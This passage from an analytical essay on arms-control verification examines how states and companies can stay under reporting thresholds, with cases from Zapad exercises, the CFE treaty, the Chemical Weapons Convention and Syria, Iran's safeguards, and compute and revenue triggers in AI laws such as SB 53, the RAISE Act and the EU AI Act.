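The next large exercise was Allied Resolve, a readiness check that Russia and Belarus held in February 2022. They declared no more than 9,000 troops, which they said did not require even a notification. Taranov (2025), in *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, counts 638 passenger wagons that carried Russian soldiers into Belarus. At 50 to 72 people a wagon, that is roughly 32,000 to 46,000 soldiers. The method is crude, but even its lowest result is more than three times the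 declared maximum. Neighbours care about these numbers because the forces in an exercise can be used to attack, as these were when they invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

### Zapad-2025

The most recent Zapad took place in September 2025, and this time Belarus was more open than the rules required. Belarusian officials had said in October 2024 that the exercise would exceed 13,000 troops. In May 2025 they announced a cut of almost half and moved the main activities away from the western border. The figure for the Belarusian stage fell to about 7,000, below the thresholds for both notification and observation. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) reports that Belarus still notified all participating states and invited observers, whereas Russia had stopped implementing the Vienna Document after its 2022 invasion.

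Belarus had earlier ruled out inviting Poland, Latvia and Estonia because they had not hosted Belarusian observers. According to the Delegation of the Russian Federation (2025), it eventually invited every OSCE state, and military diplomats from 23 countries attended. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reported that American officers were among the observers. Taranov attributes the smaller exercise to Russia's need for troops in Ukraine and doubts the claims of goodwill. That need may well explain the exercise's size, but it does not explain why Belarus invited observers it had no duty to invite.

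On 16 September Vladimir Putin visited the exercise and said that 100,000 personnel were taking part at 41 training grounds, according to the Kremlin's *Zapad-2025 joint strategic exercise* (2025). Lithuania's State Security Department, which has little reason to play down Russian exercises, estimated up to 30,000 in both countries. The department judged it highly likely that Putin had inflated his figure for deterrence.

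| Exercise | Figure given under the Vienna Document or for the Belarusian stage | Wider official figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 at any one time in one district | More than 120,000 over all stages, including civilians | None independent of the official figure |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 in both countries | None | 60,000–70,000 (NATO); about 100,000 (Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service) |
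| Zapad-2021 | 12,800 in Belarus; 6,400 in Russia | About 200,000 | About 200,000 (Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service) |
| Zapad-2025 | About 7,000 in Belarus | 100,000 | Up to 30,000 (Lithuania's State Security Department) |

### Evidence of intent

The best evidence that Russia aimed to stay below the threshold is the pattern over many years. NATO's list of annual exercises gives announced totals of between 8,000 and 12,700 soldiers for every exercise in the Western and Southern districts from 2008 to 2017. For exercises in the Eastern and Central districts, which NATO describes as outside the document's area, Russia announced 100,000 in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015. A Central district exercise in 2011 had only 12,000, so the contrast is not perfect. But it is hard to see a military reason why Russia would need eight times as many soldiers for an exercise in Siberia as for one on the border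 with NATO.

After Kavkaz-2008, for which Russia announced 8,000 troops, General Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper that the figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. In 2009, according to Sutyagin, Russia presented the episodes of one exercise, Osen ("Autumn"), as three separate exercises with different names, almost exactly as in the three-times-6,000 example.

None of this proves that any particular declared number was a lie. For Kavkaz-2016 and Zapad-2021, a narrow reading of "single operational command" explains the published statements at least as well as a false count does, and Russia defended its reading to the states it had to persuade. The large totals that officials announce later cannot show whether a declared number was false either, because they include civilians, sailors and troops outside the area, and a government that wants to look strong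 has reason to exaggerate them, as Putin probably did in 2025.

Proper observation would show whether a state had split an exercise, but the state has to invite observers only when its own count reaches 13,000 troops. By splitting the exercise to stay below that number, it avoids the best means of detection and leaves only a small yearly quota of inspections.

### Relabelling army divisions as coastal defence

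A state can also keep its forces together and move them into a category that the rule does not cover. The Soviet Union tried this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. The legally binding treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also set limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Soviet share of the tanks was 13,150.

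Around the time of the signing, Moscow transferred several motor rifle divisions from the army to the navy and called them coastal defence forces. It then argued that the treaty did not limit the equipment of coastal defence units or of naval infantry, the Soviet marines. The disputed equipment came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The tanks alone equalled about 7 per cent of the Soviet tank allowance.

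The Soviet Union based its argument on the negotiating mandate, which the two alliances had agreed in January 1989 and which excluded naval forces. Marines belong to the navy, so on this view the talks had never covered their tanks. The argument is reasonable for the older marine units but weak for divisions that had belonged to the army until Moscow renamed them.

The other signatories pointed to Article III of the treaty, which applies the limits to all weapons of the five types within the area, whichever service holds them. It then lists exceptions, including equipment for research and development, museum pieces, weapons awaiting export and certain vehicles of internal security forces, but not the weapons of naval infantry or coastal defence. The negotiators had also shown that they could treat naval weapons separately, since a declaration alongside the treaty set its own ceiling for land-based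 naval aircraft. Under the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, a negotiating mandate can help to explain an obscure text, but this text was fairly clear. The Soviet reading would also have let any government exempt a tank division by transferring it to the navy.

Before the signing, Moscow moved tens of thousands of its other tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, out of the treaty's area. Western governments disliked this, but those weapons had left the region the treaty was meant to make safer, whereas the coastal divisions' tanks stayed in Europe.

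The dispute held up ratification for months, and the Bush administration would not send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow gave way. The two foreign ministers reached an agreement at the start of June 1991, and all the signatories accepted it in Vienna on 14 June. The Soviet Union did not withdraw its interpretation, and it could keep the coastal divisions. But it promised in a legally binding statement to make equal cuts in its other forces, so that its total, including the disputed weapons, would stay within the limits. A separate political pledge committed it to destroy or convert some of the equipment beyond the Urals.

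The other signatories could insist on this because Moscow wanted a treaty they had not yet ratified. They had no similar leverage over Zapad under the Vienna Document. As Sutyagin complained in 2017, Russia still received full information about its neighbours' exercises while it split up its own.

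## Definitions fixed in the treaty and checked by inspectors

Russia could keep its own reading of "single operational command" because no institution had the power to overrule it. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material give the reporting state less discretion. They define most of their terms, have standing organisations apply them, and provide for inspectors who check declarations against what they find on site. Syria and Iran have still escaped much of this control, in different ways.

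The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and must report every year on civilian plants that make or use chemicals with military potential. The reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### An open ban and closed lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, much as the biological treaty does. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a state could hardly justify holding ten tonnes of sarin for research. Munitions specifically designed to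 release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even when empty.

The ban therefore covers chemicals that the Convention does not list. Chlorine is unlisted, and waterworks and plastics factories use it in huge amounts, but a cylinder of it is still a chemical weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a town. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the OPCW established that Syrian government forces used chlorine as well as sarin.

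The drafters based declarations on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, because a purpose test would have depended on each plant manager's account of what he intended. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses outside weapons, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals with large civilian markets, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a flowchart for identifying these chemicals.

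Like any fixed list, the schedules go out of date. Members first amended them in 2019, adding the Novichok nerve agents a year after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Novichoks had been illegal as weapons since 1997, but until the amendment a laboratory that made a small amount did not have to declare it.

The Convention's Verification Annex, also in the OPCW's text, sets one quantity for declaration and usually a higher one for routine inspection.

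| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (sarin, sulphur mustard) | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A: amiton and PFIB, both highly toxic | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B (thiodiglycol, a mustard ingredient) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
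| Schedule 3 (phosgene) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures apply to a chemical that a plant produces, processes or consumes. Article II defines all three verbs. Processing, for example, means a physical operation, such as mixing, that leaves the chemical unchanged. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, only production counts.

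### A plant near the limit

An ink maker uses thiodiglycol, a solvent that is one chemical step from mustard gas. In 2024 the company processes 1,010 kilograms, just over the one-tonne threshold, so its site goes into the national declaration. In each of the next three years it processes 990 kilograms. The rule covers any of the previous three calendar years, as well as plans for the coming one, so the site must still appear in the declarations for 2025 and 2026 and drops out in 2027. A competitor that has never processed more than 990 kilograms does not have to file a declaration.

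Neither company can expect a routine inspection, because those start above 10 tonnes. The gap between the declaration and inspection limits makes it harder for a site to hide by trimming its use. A site that stays at 9.9 tonnes avoids inspectors but still has to declare that figure, and the OPCW can notice if the same figure recurs every year. The gap is smaller under the Vienna Document, where the troop limit for observers is only about 1.4 times the limit for notification.

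The Annex also covers the warehouse across the road better than the solvent rule did. It defines a plant site by local integration and "one operational control", and lists the shared facilities that belong to the site, including warehouse storage. A manager might still dispute how close the warehouse must be to count as local, but a separate postal address would not help her exclude it.

Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before arriving at a Schedule 2 site and may stay for up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 site, they give 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24. They compare production records with the declaration and take samples to look for listed chemicals that the state left out. If something is unclear, they can ask to see other parts of the site, but at Schedule 3 sites they must agree the extent of that access with the state. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together,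 the yearly limit on inspections in a state is three plus 5 per cent of the number of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could expect up to eight inspections a year, and a country with 1,000 could expect at most 20, equal to 2 per cent of its sites.

### Closing gaps by joint decision

Even these definitions left questions open. Suppose a factory turns chemical A into chemical C, and a Schedule 2 chemical, B, forms and is consumed along the way without ever leaving the pipework. The Convention defines production as a chemical's "formation through chemical reaction", which seems to cover B, but a government could argue that a plant has not produced a chemical it never isolated. This matters for arms control because a factory that makes B inside its pipes might be able to extract it.

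The member states settled the point in the OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of "Captive Use"* (2004). Production includes such a chemical if it lasts long enough for the plant to isolate it, even if the plant normally does not. Members gave themselves until January 2005 to apply this to Schedule 2 chemicals and until January 2006 for Schedule 3. In the OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of "Captive Use"* (2005), they extended the rule to Schedule 1, although their scientific advisers knew of no plant to which it would apply. They had also agreed in 1997 that a plant must declare Schedule 2 chemicals that it destroys in its waste system, so the exemption that helped the solvent factory does not apply here.

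Rules for diluted chemicals took longer to settle. The Convention generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk, but it leaves the concentration limits to later guidelines. In the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), members exempted mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. The ink maker could use this limit to avoid a declaration. It must declare the 1.24 tonnes of thiodiglycol in four tonnes of a 31 per cent solution, but not the 1.16 tonnes in four tonnes of a 29 per cent solution.

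For the more dangerous Schedule 2A chemicals, members asked their scientists for advice and hoped to decide the following year, but the decision took nine years. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures with 1 per cent or less. Mixtures with between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical itself is below the inspection limit. A plant that processes 900 kilograms of amiton a year in a 5 per cent mixture is exempt, but one that processes 1,100 kilograms has to declare it.

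Governments still have to put a joint decision into national law. The United States applied a 30 per cent limit to Schedule 2A mixtures until July 2023, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on a lower one in 2011. According to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), the agency then lowered the limit only to 10 per cent, because a 1998 statute forbids routine reporting requirements for weaker mixtures. A large quantity of amiton in a 5 per cent mixture would thus be reportable under the international guidelines but not under American law. This makes little practical difference, since the three chemicals have very few commercial uses and the agency expected few, if any, new reports. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had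 put the 2009 decision into effect.

### Testing Syria's declaration

A state that joins the Convention first declares its weapons, and at that point only the state knows whether the list is complete. Syria joined in September 2013 to avert American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW coordinated the destruction of everything on the list.

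In 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what Syria's declaration had left out. The team compared Syria's statements with documents, interviews and samples, and the OPCW eventually recorded 26 outstanding issues. One concerned a production plant that Syria said it had never used. In 2020 the OPCW's staff concluded that Syria had used the plant to produce nerve agents, fill weapons with them, or both.

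Syria said it was cooperating. The UN Security Council's *Syria's Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention* summarises a 2021 meeting at which Niger's delegate thought the repeated exchanges pointed to differing interpretations. That year Syria refused a visa to one of the experts on the OPCW's team, and the OPCW did not send the team. Members had already suspended Syria's voting rights after the OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, but Syria still did not open the sites.

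The sites opened after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and the organisation had reason to suspect about 100 further sites beyond the original 26. Some rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Fernando Arias, who then headed the OPCW, said the finds confirmed that the old government had withheld information, according to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. Russia's delegate at the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, but the treaty defines a chemical munition so clearly that Syria could not plausibly have omitted the bombs by reading the definition narrowly. To hide them, it had to make a false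 statement, which inspectors with access could disprove.

In June 2026 Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration. Syria regained its rights in July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which were empty, according to Defence24. At that stage 19 of the 26 issues were unresolved, and the OPCW still did not consider the original declaration accurate and complete. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a team had just identified more equipment, probably linked to making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role in Disposing of the Legacy of Assad's Programme* (2026).

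### When nuclear reporting begins

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state concludes its own agreement with the agency, based on a model the IAEA published in 1972. Under the model, the state accounts for its nuclear material and the agency checks the accounts, so both need to know at what point material must be included.

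Mills grind uranium ore and turn it into a concentrate known as yellowcake. Other plants purify the concentrate and convert it for use in fuel or for enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Full accounting starts only when material of a "composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically enriched" leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Before that point, a state generally reports only imports and exports.

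The word "suitable" leaves some room for interpretation. For years the IAEA treated the finished product of a conversion plant as the starting point, so purified uranium still inside the plant was left out of the accounts. The IAEA moved the starting point to an earlier stage in policy papers of 2003 and 2013, and now counts even a concentrate if it is pure enough. Past the starting point, there is no minimum quantity like the ink maker's one-tonne threshold. The IAEA exempts small amounts, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium in total, only if the state asks.

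A state could finish building a new plant before it contains any uranium, so the rules also need a deadline for reporting the plant. The model agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and leaves the timetable to Code 3.1 of separate documents called Subsidiary Arrangements. The 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally required the information 180 days before a plant first received material. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's Board of Governors called for earlier notice, and under modified Code 3.1 a state reports as soon as it decides to build. If a government approves a plant in January 2026 and the plant receives its first uranium in January 2030, the old rule requires a report in July 2029 and the modified rule requires one three and a half years earlier.

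### Iran and modified Code 3.1

Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003. In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the rule and going back to the 1976 version. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change.

The IAEA replied that Iran could not do this alone. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows the two parties to change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement, and the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. The agency's argument is stronger, because Article 39 does not mention ratification by parliament and Iran had accepted the modified rule for four years before it raised the point. In 2009, however, the agency's legal adviser told the Board that although Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its obligations under the arrangements, it was difficult to call reporting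 under the earlier version a breach of the safeguards agreement itself.

The dispute began to matter in practice in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after it returned to the old rule. The agency had information that design work had begun in 2006, when the modified rule applied even by Iran's account. If a state must report a plant once it makes a "decision to build", the duty starts on a date that the state knows better than inspectors do.

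Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, and the IAEA repeated its objection. Iran was still not applying the rule on 12 June 2025, when it told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and the visit never took place, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The modified rule required Iran to supply preliminary plans when it decided to build, but under the 1976 rule it could say that nothing was due until 180 days before uranium arrived.

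By then the dispute had spread from one code to the whole agreement. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, as Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026) records. Iran's mission in Vienna responded in September 2026 that the agreement contains no provisions for wartime, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran*. This is true, but the omission does not create a right to suspend the agreement. Iran's practical objection is more serious, because a state under attack has reason to fear that the sites it declares will become targets. Iran told the IAEA in November that inspections could not resume while American threats continued, as JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections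 until US military threat removed* reports.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station that month, and the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency's inability to reach that conclusion is not evidence that Iran diverted material.

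### What the limits depended on

The shared lists did the most to stop states from defining their own duties. An official comparing 1,010 kilograms with a limit of one tonne has much less to decide than one defining a biodefence "programme". Governments could agree on such lists because they completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their chemical weapons. Member states could close remaining gaps with a decision that bound everyone to the same reading, whereas the biological declarations have no standing body that can do this. The convention's members closed these gaps slowly, and mostly where little money or military advantage was at stake.

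Access to sites was more fragile. Syria joined the Convention under threat of air strikes, and a change of government opened the places it had hidden. After strikes on Iran, inspectors lost almost all access there. The IAEA was legally right about Code 3.1, but it could not itself make Iran comply and could only report the matter to governments that disagreed about what to do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a way to challenge a false or missing declaration. Any member may ask another to clarify a doubtful situation, and may demand a challenge inspection at any location in that state's territory, declared or not. The state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, which included most of the dispute over Syria. A government that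 requests one has to accuse another in public, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

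## What AI laws use to decide which models and developers are covered

Most AI reporting rules set a numerical threshold, as the chemical schedules do. The threshold is usually based on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU sets it at 10^25. The other criteria differ more. Some laws add a test of cost or revenue, and the EU lets a regulator include models below the threshold and lets companies argue that a model above it should not be included.

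In the table, a trigger is sufficient if meeting it is enough for a model or developer to be covered, and necessary if no model or developer is covered without meeting it.

| Rule | Trigger | Necessary or sufficient | Who applies it first | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Both, until the Commerce Department set its own conditions | Developer | Commerce Department, by rewriting the conditions |
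| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | Each necessary; sufficient together | Developer, which also assessed the cost | Courts |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; for the fuller duties, also revenue above $500 million | Each necessary; sufficient together | Developer | Courts |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Courts; a state office can make detailed rules |
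| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Courts |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, a figure set by decree | Necessary | Operator of the AI system | Science ministry |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Compute is not necessary, and is sufficient only if the provider fails to rebut the presumption | Provider | European Commission, then the EU courts |

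### Two earlier American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" twice, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes both definitions. The longer one covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters whose performance was "high", or could easily be made so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. Two companies with the same model could easily have disagreed about whether its performance was "high".

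The shorter definition determined who had to report until the Commerce Department could write its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. The limit for biology was a thousand times lower because even a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

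California's SB 1047 had two quite different definitions of a covered model in 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. Developers learn to get more from each operation, so a 2027 model might match that performance with 3 × 10^25 operations, and that version would still have covered it.

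After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test and added a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. Because both were required, the cost test could only exclude models. At first it excluded none, since any training run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024. But computing gets cheaper, and the bill let an agency change the compute threshold from 2027, while only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

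The bill's cost threshold also required developers to make an estimate, because cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Suppose a company needs slightly more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Training takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 it costs $97 million and the model is not. Cloud prices vary with contract length, region and order size, so a company might find support for either price.

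The phrase gave developers less freedom than the clauses in trade and legal-assistance treaties that depend on what a state "considers" necessary. A court could have asked whether an assessment was reasonable and rejected one based on a single unusually cheap supplier. It would have been harder to reject an assessment from a company that chose the lower of two defensible averages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court interpreted the phrase.

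The original text of New York's RAISE Act, in a State Senate version, used almost the same words, defining the cost of computation "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

### The shared definition in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer, but the act does not specify exactly which operations count. The definition has no cost test and does not require the developer to assess anything "reasonably".

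A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and "intends to use" that much computing power. So at the start of a training run, the label depends on a plan that usually only the developer knows. This matters less than it might, because the developer doesn't have to publish a report about a model until releasing it.

SB 53 sets an exact compute threshold but defines "foundation model" imprecisely. The model must be trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A chatbot clearly meets all three conditions. A developer that spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model of proteins and genomes could argue that its data are narrow and its output is specialised, so it has nothing to report. Executive Order 14110 would have covered the same model at a two-thousandth of that computation.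 SB 53 has no separate threshold for biology, even though it lists assistance with biological weapons among its catastrophic risks.

New York adopted the same definition by amending its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the test of more than $100 million in computing costs and adopted California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

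Illinois followed in 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and the bill cleared both chambers on 29 May. The governor signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

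A shared definition lets developers classify a model once instead of three times, but a gap in the wording, such as the one for biological models, can appear in all three states.

The laws differ in whether the state finds out who considers itself covered. Under SB 53, a company that decides it is not a frontier developer files nothing and tells nobody. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company must name its owners and contacts, renew the statement every two years, and correct it sooner if something material changes. A new office in the Department of Financial Services publishes the list of companies that have filed, so a journalist or competitor can ask why a well-known developer is missing. Illinois also requires disclosure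 statements.

New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement applies to anyone who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define, although it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since no other reading makes much sense of the section, but a company could dispute that.

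### Who can change the number

American export controls showed how quickly a computing threshold can go out of date. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and these take effect only if the legislature passes them.

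The California Department of Technology invited public comments until June 2026. The act requires the department to consider whether a company can know before training that it will be covered, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The present definition does well on the first two points but badly on the third. Anyone can look up a publicly traded company's revenue, but outsiders usually have to estimate its training compute unless the company publishes it.

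New York's office can adopt rules to implement its act, so it could explain how to count operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, so the office probably could not replace 10^26 with another figure. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, avoids this problem by leaving the figure to a presidential decree. The European Commission can also change the EU's threshold without a new law.

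### What a revenue test does

SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, each with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The first had revenues of $600 million that year, while the second had revenues of $80 million and paid for the training with part of the $5 billion it raised from investors. Only the first would be a large frontier developer.

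Both companies are frontier developers. Each must publish a short report when it releases its model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Each must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only the company with $600 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use. The other company does not have to say in its report whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

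A developer's classification can also change while its model stays the same. If the smaller company's revenues rise to $900 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. If they then fall to $450 million in 2028, it stops being one in 2029, even if far more people are using the model by then.

The bill's revenue threshold was $100 million until amendments in September 2025 raised it to $500 million. A frontier developer with revenues of $300 million would have had the full set of duties under the earlier text but has only the basic ones under the law, with no change to its models.

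Revenue is still a reasonable test because companies already measure it, and a developer that understated it would have to deceive its accountants and tax authorities as well as the AI regulator. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the rules by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales. A revenue threshold also exempts small companies, where writing risk assessments that a large company could assign to one team might take up much of the staff's time.

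The legislature said it aimed to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already largely achieves this, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations is neither small in the ordinary sense nor far behind the frontier. The revenue test mainly relieves companies that have a lot of capital but few customers, as new and ambitious AI laboratories often do. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper and companies with modest budgets can cross 10^26.

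The legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be needed. Revenue is therefore a poor test of which models the public should know about, though it is a reasonable test of who should bear the cost of paperwork. A legislature could require every frontier developer to disclose the results of its risk assessments, and require the longer planning documents only from those with high revenue.

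### Europe's two layers

The EU's AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market, to supply basic documentation for those models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce its risks. Neither duty depends on the provider's revenue.

The act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, but it sets no test for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets this test but is too narrow to count, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP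 still counts if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines show how the Commission, which alone enforces these rules, intends to use its powers. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

Under the act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

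The definition of high-impact capabilities depends on the most advanced models at the time, so a model can qualify one year and not the next. The European Commission accepts that this level changes. The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, however, does not adjust automatically. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed ten times that amount, so the presumption now also covers models well behind the most advanced ones. Their providers can try to rebut it.

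The rules are less clear about very capable models below the threshold. The EU AI Act's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, and does not limit this to models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines are narrower, and for now apply the duty only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when a developer modifies a high-impact model heavily enough to become the provider of a new one.

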